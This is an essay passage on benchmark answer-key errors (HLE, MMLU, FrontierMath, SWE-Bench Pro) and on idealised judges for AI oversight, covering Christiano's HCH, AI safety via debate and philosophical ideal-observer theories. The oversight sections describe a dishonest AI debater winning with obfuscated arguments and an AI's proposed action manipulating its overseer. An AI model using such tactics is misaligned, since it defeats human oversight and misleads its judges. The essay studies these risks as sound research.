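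*GAPS* (2025) makes a related criticism of HealthBench, that its criteria rest on physicians' opinions with no formal link to medical evidence. It proposes generating criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, with a grade for the strength of the evidence. Experts write guidelines too, and guidelines from 1980 would not have mentioned the bacterium. But when a criterion cites a trial, a sceptic can check the trial instead of having to rely on a physician's opinion.

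The last difficulty is that the AI may know more than its reviewers. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored unaided physicians on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on HealthBench Professional even when the physicians had unlimited time and internet access.

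Physicians lost to the models in both tests, even though physicians wrote the criteria. This can happen because it is easier to list what a good reply should contain than to include all of it every time, and several physicians working on a rubric will think of more points than one physician writing a reply. The results therefore don't show that the models know things the physicians don't. The tests couldn't show that, because a correct point that no physician had thought of would earn nothing, and could lose marks if it contradicted a criterion.

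Experts can still be useful in that situation if they check the model's reasons against something outside the panel. None of EduPanel's 12 raters noticed that the video put the copying of DNA in the wrong stage. Once the AI pointed out the error, any of them could have checked it in a biology textbook.

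## Auditing an answer key that experts have written

A developer can check an expert answer key by looking up the answers to the questions on which a model and the key disagree. This used to be a poor use of time, because the model was usually wrong. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded mistakes are really mistakes in the key.

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A model answers 97% of the questions correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong, and it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The developer will mark it wrong on every question with a wrong key (5% of the test) and on 3% of the rest (2.85% of the test), for a total of 7.85%. But the model answered 97% of the wrongly keyed questions correctly, which is 4.85% of the test. So about 62% of its recorded mistakes (4.85 / 7.85) are correct answers.

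In general, if a share $e$ of the keys is wrong and the model's true accuracy is $a$, the share of recorded mistakes that are really correct answers is

$$\frac{ea}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}$$

For a model that is right only 60% of the time, with the same 5% of keys wrong, 3 / 43, or 7%, of the answers marked wrong are actually right. A developer who reads those marked errors will learn something about the model from nearly all of them, whereas most of the stronger model's marked errors come from mistakes in the key.

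Errors in the key also limit even a perfect model to 95%, but on these assumptions they don't change which model comes first. The order can change if some models give the same wrong answers as the key. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 97% and scores 92.15%. A second model repeats every mistake in the key, perhaps because its training data included the test, and is right on 93% of the other questions. It scores higher, at 93.35%, although its true accuracy is only 88.35%.

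Revising a benchmark can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after other researchers revised GSM8K, a school mathematics test in which about 5% of the questions were invalid.

### Humanity's Last Exam, question by question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many subjects, usually called HLE. According to the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), models already scored above 90% on popular tests, which made it hard to measure the best models.

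In July 2025 Andrew White of the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in the key were probably wrong. In February 2026 a team at the Chinese company Alibaba published a check of the whole test, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The audit had two stages. In the first, outside specialists separately judged each question's problem, stored answer and author's explanation. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In the second, internal reviewers weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they found nothing wrong with the problem or the answer and no serious ambiguity. Only 668 questions passed.

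The second stage dealt with questions that looked fixable. Two teams of experts independently proposed a repair for each question. A repair could change the problem, the explanation or the answer, but not the skill the question tested. Models generated further repairs, and the internal experts chose one version or combined several. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set.

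These numbers don't mean that 73% of HLE was wrong. Zhai and colleagues required positive evidence that a question was sound, and many of the revised questions needed only a better explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The test results give a rough idea of how many needed more. The team scored seven models on the text questions, averaging five attempts at each:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, after revision | Questions with a changed problem or answer, original | The same questions, after revision |
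|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose problem or answer the audit changed, and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the audit changed about 26% of the text questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. Some gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to a point.

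The models' ranking stayed the same, except that one tie broke, so the original key was a much better guide to their order than to their accuracy. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the seven models, comes from Alibaba, but its gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones.

The scores on the revised questions are surprisingly high. By the same arithmetic, Grok 4.1 scored about 24% on the questions that kept their problem and answer, and 43% on the changed ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% and 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. Clearer wording may have made the revised questions easier, and the unchanged group still includes the uncertain questions, some of which probably have wrong keys. But the repairs may also have brought the answers closer to those that models tend to give. The models that proposed repairs saw earlier models' answers first, and the experts who made the final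 choice saw those proposals. Zhai and colleagues say they never treated agreement between models as proof. Asking new experts to answer the revised questions without seeing any proposed answer would show whether that precaution was enough to prevent this bias.

One of their corrections depends on how the question is interpreted. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model should accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers when they do the same calculation in different ways. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the formula. The revision is right about the algorithm, but the original author seems to have been thinking of real hardware, where "less than 1" was defensible.

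### What the uncertain questions mean for the expert standard

The experts had no agreed answer to the 689 uncertain questions. Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain if settling it would need unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source or knowledge that the team lacked, or if the experts still disagreed. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. The set therefore includes both questions that may have no single answer and questions that no suitable specialist reviewed.

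How often reviewers were unsure varied widely by subject. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, they judged 59.6% of the stored answers right and 36.8% wrong, and were unsure about very few. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they were unsure about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers. A mathematician can often check an answer by redoing the calculation, but an engineer may first need to know which convention the author intended.

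If an answer counts as correct only when informed experts agree on it, more than a quarter of the questions in HLE have no correct answer yet. Anyone who scores a model on all 2,500 questions is judging its answers to those questions against the question-writer's opinion. Zhai and colleagues sensibly kept the uncertain questions and labelled each with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed, so that others can try to settle them.

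HLE-Diamond is a later, smaller version of HLE. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) calls it refined, and replaced the original with it in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions with open answers, which a language model compares with the key. We can't tell from the even split how the makers chose the questions within each half. Unless they added new ones, at least 332 of the 1,000 must be questions that Zhai and colleagues revised or left uncertain, because only 668 passed unchanged.

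How auditors choose which questions to keep affects what a score means. Keeping only the questions on which strong models match the key would remove most of the wrong answers, but also the right ones that no model can find yet. It would also keep any mistake that the models share with the key. A fresh review by experts would be slower but wouldn't have this bias.

### When twelve models reject the key

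MMLU is an older multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found copying mistakes, where the source had B as the answer and MMLU had C, as well as more complicated errors. It introduced MMLU-Redux, a part of the test that experts re-examined.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models to look for more errors in MMLU's answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. MMLU-Redux had already found the key wrong on 34 of these. Yue and Vance found it wrong on another 29, for a total of 63, and left the remaining six unresolved.

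One question was about how US net exports and GDP change when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Of the 69 keys this signal flagged, at least 63 (91%) were wrong, and the other six cases are unresolved. But the signal missed most of the errors that researchers already knew about. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and on only 34 of those did all 12 models agree on the same answer, different from the original key.

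These figures allow a rough estimate of the total number of errors. If the signal catches 40% of all wrong keys, as it did with the known ones, then its 63 finds imply about 158 wrong keys, or 3% of the questions. MMLU-Redux and the 12 models together have found 114 of them, so more than 40 would still be in the key. This assumes that errors outside MMLU-Redux are as easy to detect as those inside it.

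The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63 questions (97%). On one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and on the other, experts chose a third answer. Yue and Vance examined only cases where the models rejected the key, so the 97% can't be applied to all unanimous answers and doesn't justify replacing the key with the models' consensus. The result doesn't show how often all 12 models agree with a key that is wrong. A new key based on their consensus would repeat every such mistake, and comparing the two keys wouldn't reveal any of them.

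Precision also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose 3% of keys are wrong and a filter catches 40% of those, or 1.2% of all questions. If the models unanimously make the same mistake on another 0.1% of questions, 92% of the flags are real key errors. If they make the same mistake on another 5%, that figure drops to 19%, even though the filter catches just as many wrong keys. MMLU is now easy for leading models, so it is close to the first case.

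*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical tests. On MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams, all eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and the key marked 13.4% of those unanimous answers wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and the key marked 79% of those unanimous answers wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong may be right, since medical keys have errors too, but such errors probably don't explain most of the 79%.

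A responsible auditor treats each flag from such a filter as a reason to look at the question again. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) does this with MMStar, a test of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every usable answer from three models was the same option, and that option differed from the key. The study calls these questions "candidates" because models can agree on a wrong answer. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the pairing of answers between questions.

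### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. Epoch AI then had other reviewers check a random sample, and they found errors in about one problem in 20.

The next estimate was far higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the figure at 42%. The new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Error rates were similar in the easier tiers (128 of 300 problems) and the hardest tier (19 of 50).

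If the first reviewers' sample had the same error rate as the whole set, they noticed only about one error in eight. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since the May notice counted "fatal" errors and the 42% may include milder ones. The gap is still easy to understand, because checking a problem that takes days to solve can take days too. A reviewer with less time will tend to follow the author's argument and find a subtle mistake as convincing as the author did. A second review may therefore report a low error rate because the reviewers could check so little.

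Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the problems private. This stops models from learning the answers in training, but hardly anyone outside Epoch can check the answers for mistakes. OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the set, so it can find errors in the answer key more easily than its competitors can.

### Hidden tests with unstated requirements

SWE-Bench Pro uses hidden tests instead of an answer key. A model receives a description of a change to a real software project and writes the code, and the tests check whether it works. OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks showed that the tests contain the same kind of human choices as an answer key.

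According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks that looked faulty, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the project, ran the tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers assessed each task from its description, tests and reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis. The agent review put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers put it at 249 (34.1%).

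Two of the four main faults concerned requirements that the model couldn't see. Some tests accepted only one implementation when others would have worked equally well. Some descriptions left out a requirement that the tests enforced and that nobody could reasonably infer. In an invented example, the task is to write a function that reports a missing file, and the hidden test passes only if the message reads "File not found". A model that writes "No such file" meets the description but fails the test. According to OpenAI, the problem arose because programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change, often after long discussions that the model never sees.

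A failed test may therefore mean only that the model chose differently from the original programmer. The audit's results also depend on judgement. An agent with access to the whole project can sometimes resolve an ambiguity by studying the surrounding code, and how much of that a model should do is a matter of opinion. This may partly explain why the engineers called more tasks broken.

A misleading description also lowers a model's score, because it points the model towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining fault, a test that checks too little, raises a model's score by letting incomplete work pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Even the higher figure may be too low, because both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks.

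Some models must be passing broken tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% of the 731 tasks is 587. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482, so a model with that score passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain at most about 69 of those passes. On the others, the model must have guessed the unstated requirement, worked it out from the project's code or remembered the original solution from its training data. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

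### Questions on which weaker models do better

Checking for unanimous disagreement involves only the answers to one question at a time. Truong and colleagues instead use a method from educational testing theory, looking at how marks on a question relate to marks on the rest of the test. If a test measures one ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each question. When weaker models do better on a question than stronger ones, something may be wrong with the question.

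They start from the common practice of summarising a model's performance by its average score. If the average really contains everything the test can reveal about a model's ability, the marks must follow the Rasch model, in which the probability that model $i$ gets question $j$ right is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - z_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer rises with ability on every question, so models that answer one question correctly should tend to answer the others correctly too. The correlation between any two questions, or between a question and the total score, therefore can't be negative except by chance.

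For example, six models might score 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 on a test. On one question, only the models that scored 50, 60 and 80 match the key. The correlation between matching the key and the total score is about −0.68, so the question is worth checking. A likely explanation is that the key contains a common mistake, which the best models avoid.

Truong and colleagues applied three statistics of this kind to nine benchmarks. They ranked each benchmark's questions by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts then inspected the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. In GSM8K, the experts found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed. For one flawed question, the scoring software accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". In a test of AI safety, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took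 the word literally got better marks.

Each statistic missed some invalid questions that another found. A valid question can also have a negative correlation if it requires a skill that the rest of the test doesn't. The method needs many models, preferably 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

It can't replace the unanimity filter either. When every model is marked wrong on a question, the marks don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. With Yue and Vance's 12 models, the method therefore can't flag any of the 69 questions where the models all gave answers that differed from the key. Neither method can find a wrong key that every model matches.

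Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K. About 30 were invalid, and o1 was right about 98% of the questions it called invalid. This is limited evidence that o1 can find wrong answers in a key, because about 93% of the invalid questions had a problem with the scoring software and only about one had a wrong key.

### Challenge first, score afterwards

In the DeepFact project's audit-then-score routine, a model can challenge a stored label but must supply evidence. If the evidence holds up, the researchers change the label before scoring.

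Requiring evidence is better than counting votes. A single model with a good source can overturn a key that 11 others accept, and a reviewer can read the source without being able to solve the problem. *Unanimously Wrong* offers some support for this. When the researchers showed models evidence against a unanimous answer and asked them to reconsider, the models changed 14–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of 746 answers. Even after seeing the evidence, the models kept most of the wrong answers, so a model's failure to revise an answer isn't a good reason to keep it.

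The weak point is the reviewer who rules on the challenges. EduPanel's experts accepted more than half of the planted errors when an AI supplied reasons for them, and a reviewer who sees one persuasive challenge after another could also accept false ones. A developer could measure this by including some false challenges to labels known to be right and counting how many the reviewer accepts.

### Correcting only the items that models get wrong

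Audit-then-score and the other methods tend to examine the questions that models get wrong, because a matching answer gives no reason to challenge the key. In a small example from *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, the researchers rechecked a multiple-choice key only if none or one of the models had matched it. They corrected two errors in a high-school exam, but any wrong key that two or more models had matched stayed in place.

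Rechecking only the questions a model is marked wrong on can make its score a worse estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys, and a model's true accuracy is 90%. On the 50 questions with wrong keys, the model gives the right answer 30 times, repeats the key's mistake 15 times and makes a different mistake 5 times. It also gets 870 of the other 950 questions right. With the original key it scores 885, which is 15 too low. The developer then rechecks the 115 answers marked wrong and corrects the 35 wrong keys among them. The model now scores 915, which is 15 too high, because the 15 keys that are still wrong all match the model's mistakes.

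The bias is worse when models are compared. If a developer rechecks only the questions its own model missed, a competitor's model gains only if it answered some of those same questions correctly. Rechecking the questions that every model missed reduces this bias, but those questions don't decide close rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models took several medical tests and all missed the same 107 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of those, and on 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician checked these verdicts, but if even half of the 60 are right, auditing only the 107 would leave many errors in the questions that most affect the ranking.

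The remedy is to recheck some of the questions that nobody disputes. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did this for four AI systems that searched American companies' annual reports for debt covenants, the conditions that a borrower has to meet. Comparing the systems' answers could not reveal a numerical threshold that all four had missed, so other models read a sample of the reports in full. When all four systems had found a threshold, these models agreed in 138 of 140 cases. When none had, the models found one in 16 of 220. The study estimates that all four systems missed the threshold in about one in eight of the reports that contain one, because they used the same rules for selecting passages and deciding what to record.

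In the example with 1,000 questions, the developer could draw 100 at random from the 885 on which the model matched the original key, and check them as carefully as the disputed ones. On average, 1.7 of the 100 would have wrong keys. Applying that rate to all 885 would lower the model's score by about 1.5 points, back to 90%. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, since finding two errors in 100 is consistent with anything from about 2 to 62 in the 885. But it can reveal errors in the model's favour, which further checks of the disputed questions cannot.

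## Defining correctness by an idealised judge

Checking a random sample of undisputed answers helps only if the reviewers can tell which are right. On hard questions, where a strong AI would be most useful, real experts have too little time and knowledge and judge inconsistently. Some researchers have therefore defined the correct answer as the one that a judge without these limits would give.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe how human judgement can fall short as a test of correctness. People can show an AI how to do some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. They can't demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognise a good one. For harder tasks, they may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, as may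 any reply to that criticism.

### What a person would approve after long thought

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for describing what is good by describing how to find out. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea a precise form, which *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes as a mathematical model of one human brain combined with an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) considered this the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

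Centuries of reflection might change the judge. Christiano worried that someone in such a strange situation could stop caring about the real world, or come to believe that the real world was a simulation too. In 2014 he described a judge much closer to an ordinary person, a human called Hugh. An AI called Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh might need only a few hours at his desk to do this.

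By this standard, the correct action is the one Hugh would approve of, even if another would have better results. If Arthur finds a brilliant chess move whose purpose Hugh would never understand, the move counts as a mistake. Christiano accepted this drawback because he expected developers to strengthen the overseer and the AI together, in small steps.

How Hugh rates actions also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. To make Arthur take the detour, Hugh would have to rate an unnecessary detour at about 0.99 or higher. The same problem affects an answer key based on a patient's full medical record. If ibuprofen is safe for most men who send the message in the earlier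 example, a chatbot that sees only the message scores best by always answering "safe", and asking about kidneys does not raise its score.

Extra time doesn't protect Hugh from manipulation either. If a computer showed a simulated Hugh every possible action, he might give the highest rating to one whose description had brainwashed him. An overseer more capable than whatever proposes the actions would be safer, and one could imagine such an overseer as many copies of Hugh working together.

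### People who consult copies of themselves

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", and the correct answer is whatever the Hugh at the top of the tree says.

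Suppose Hugh has to judge whether a one-page summary is fair to a 300-page report, but has time to read only ten pages carefully. He asks the machine for the main findings of pages 1–100, 101–200 and 201–300. Each question goes to a copy of Hugh with the same limit, so each copy divides its hundred pages among ten more copies. Those thirty read ten pages each, the three combine the answers they receive, and the Hugh at the top compares the three short lists with the summary. Together, the 34 Hughs in the tree have covered the whole report.

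If each of the 34 has an independent 2% chance of making a slip that spoils the result, the chance of at least one such slip is about 50%. Hugh can reduce this chance by asking for each part twice. But if he misunderstands the phrase "statistically significant", so does every copy. On any question that depends on that phrase, the whole tree then provides about as much evidence as a single vote.

Splitting the question can also hide a problem. A footnote on page 40 might undermine a table on page 260, but the copy who reads the footnote has never seen the table. Hugh can ask whether anything in the report undermines the table, but only if he thinks to. Supporters of HCH hope that enough such questions can replace one person reading and thinking for months, but some of their colleagues see no reason to expect that.

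Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* uses chess as an example of a question that can be divided completely into simpler ones. Christiano asks whether White can win from a given position. For each of White's moves, the person asks the machine whether White wins from the resulting position, and copies of the person do the same until they reach checkmates that anyone who knows the rules can recognise. If positions can't repeat endlessly, the answer to the original question is right. A four-year-old with the same machine would still play terribly, because a child wouldn't follow the procedure. Christiano thinks adults may be past a threshold beyond which they can answer nearly any question by patiently dividing it, but accepts that a wiser version of ourselves might see us as we see the child.

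The essay also gives a formal definition. Let $J$ be a function that answers any question, and let $R^J$ be the answers a person would give after a few days' work on each question, with $J$ available to consult. $J$ is the person's considered judgement if

$$J = R^J$$

Further reflection then leaves every answer unchanged. Such a function always exists if $J$ can answer at random. For example, $J$ can answer "Is the answer to this question no?" with "yes" half the time. A person who consults $J$ and gives the opposite answer will also say "yes" half the time, so their probabilities match.

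Many functions may satisfy this definition, though. For "Is the answer to this question yes?", a $J$ that always returns "yes" satisfies it, and so does one that always returns "no". A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* warned that some solutions might be weird. Christiano's worst case is an answer that works like a virus, causing whoever reads it to give the same answer to the next question. He hopes that careful checking would prevent this. If it doesn't, he would allow only questions that lead back to ones a person can answer directly, as chess positions lead to checkmates. Without some such restriction, a definition that depends on circular questions may not pick out one answer.

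### The answer that wins a perfect debate

In HCH, Hugh has to think of the question that exposes a mistake, but in debate an opponent has that job and is trying to win. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but it also defines the correct answer as the one that wins when both agents play as well as possible.

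In their example, a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because Bob can win by naming a better one than Alice's, if one exists. In HCH, finding the best of 1,000 destinations by comparing pairs would take about ten levels of questions.

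The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state as a hypothesis: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. There are 25 primes from 1 to 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and at least one of them must be false if they add up to 26. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that range in two, and so on:

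| Range in dispute | Primes it contains | Alice's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 95–100 | 1 | 2 |
| 98–100 | 0 | 1 |
| 98–99 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check some sums and see that 99 is 9 × 11. For the numbers up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human with a fast program $H$, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. If $H$ answers alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI supplies an answer $x$ and $H$ checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, which includes large sudoku puzzles. If Bob can reply with an objection $y$, Alice wins when

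$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

The debater has some answer that survives every possible objection. Each further exchange adds another "some" and "every" to this condition. If the number of exchanges can grow with the question, in the same limited way as $H$'s running time, perfect debate solves every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play at Go with a limit on the number of turns.

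The judge may not need to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the number of bits the judge must read need only grow logarithmically with the question's length. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it.

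In these theorems, the judge never makes a mistake on the final check, and the right answer exists before the debate. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity theory only an analogy, and list several ways a human judge could fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. If the judge firmly rejects a true premise, a false answer may win even a perfect debate and so count as "correct" by definition.

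Debate also struggles with answers that depend on chance. Alice could predict that 20 tosses of a fair coin will all land heads. Heads is plausible on each toss, so Bob can't point to one as the lie, although the whole sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance. Many weak pieces of evidence cause a similar difficulty, because a debate about one of them doesn't show how strong they are together.

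*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another problem, which Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020 and called "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't give a short rebuttal. Suppose it has 100 steps and Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. Whichever step he attacks is probably sound, so he looks wrong. With perfect play Bob would find the fault, so this doesn't refute the definition. It does mean that the winner of a real debate may not be the winner of a perfect one. (Researchers have tested debate with real judges, with mixed results.)

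Sometimes the best answer is that nobody can tell. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends it. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would then have to show an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Judges must reward only justified ignorance, since otherwise both agents could win approval by never answering.

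### Philosophers' objections to ideal judges

Philosophers have long proposed imagined judges. In 1878 Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates will ultimately agree on. In 1952 Roderick Firth explained moral claims in terms of the reactions of an "ideal observer", who knows all relevant facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with those that base morality on what God commands or prefers, so Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro* applies to both.

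Full-information accounts use a similar judge to define what is good for a particular person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises Railton's version as the claim that something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it.

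Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed in this way. To compare all the first kisses you might have, your informed self would have to know what each would be like as a first kiss, but after one of them the rest are no longer firsts. If your memory were erased each time, every kiss could be a first, but each verdict would come from someone who knew about only one kiss. Developers face a small version of this problem when they ask whether an explanation is clear to a beginner, because someone who knows everything about the subject can't read it as a beginner would.

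People's conclusions can also depend on the order in which they learn things. Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, argues that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Two copies of Hugh could read the same arguments in different orders and disagree permanently, so "what Hugh would say after unlimited reflection" would have more than one answer. A developer could call a question unsettled whenever the order changes the answer, which keeps the definition usable but leaves fewer questions with a correct answer.

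Norlin (1995) reviews two related objections that Connie Rosati made the same year. First, I may not care what my informed self wants. Understanding how my bluntness hurts my friends takes empathy, and if I have none, an empathetic adviser's wishes may matter no more to me than a chocolate lover's advice does to someone who hates chocolate. Second, to fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, an adviser would have to change character so completely that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

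Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that one is impossible. He adds that her objections apply to a judge who knows everything, and might not apply to one who knows everything this person can know. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of her objections, that the theory ties people to their present motives and leaves out who they want to become. He argues that personal ideals are among those motives.

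Norlin's more limited judge is the better choice for a developer. A pharmacist with the patient's record, a good library and a free week would be enough to judge whether a chatbot's reply about ibuprofen is correct, and the developer can at least say what that involves. The reply's correctness doesn't depend on what someone who had lived every possible life would think of it.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone would idealise at all. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no problem. Likewise, a better-informed judge is an improvement if there is an independent truth to find. But if the judge's verdict makes an answer correct, Enoch sees no good reason to prefer an informed judge to an ignorant one, except that the informed one gives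 answers we already like.

Sobel replies with the example of a careful ice-cream taster, who rinses her mouth between flavours and varies their order to learn what each one is really like. There needn't be any prior fact about which flavour she ought to prefer. Someone who wants a thing only because they misunderstand it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing. So being informed serves a purpose even if the answer ultimately depends on preferences. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

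Most questions that developers ask, such as whether ibuprofen will damage a man's kidneys, have answers that don't depend on the judge, just as the time doesn't depend on Enoch's watch. For these questions, the idealised judge is a guide to which real judges to trust. Sobel's reply matters more for questions such as how much risk the man should accept for a week without back pain. The reason to inform him first is that he would otherwise be choosing something he had misunderstood.

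Even then, somebody has to choose which idealised version of him to listen to. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that your hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value "unless you choose to let them". A version of the man who has read medical journals for a year may give different advice from one who has nursed a relative with kidney failure, and neither automatically gets to decide.

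### Allowing for mistakes that people always make

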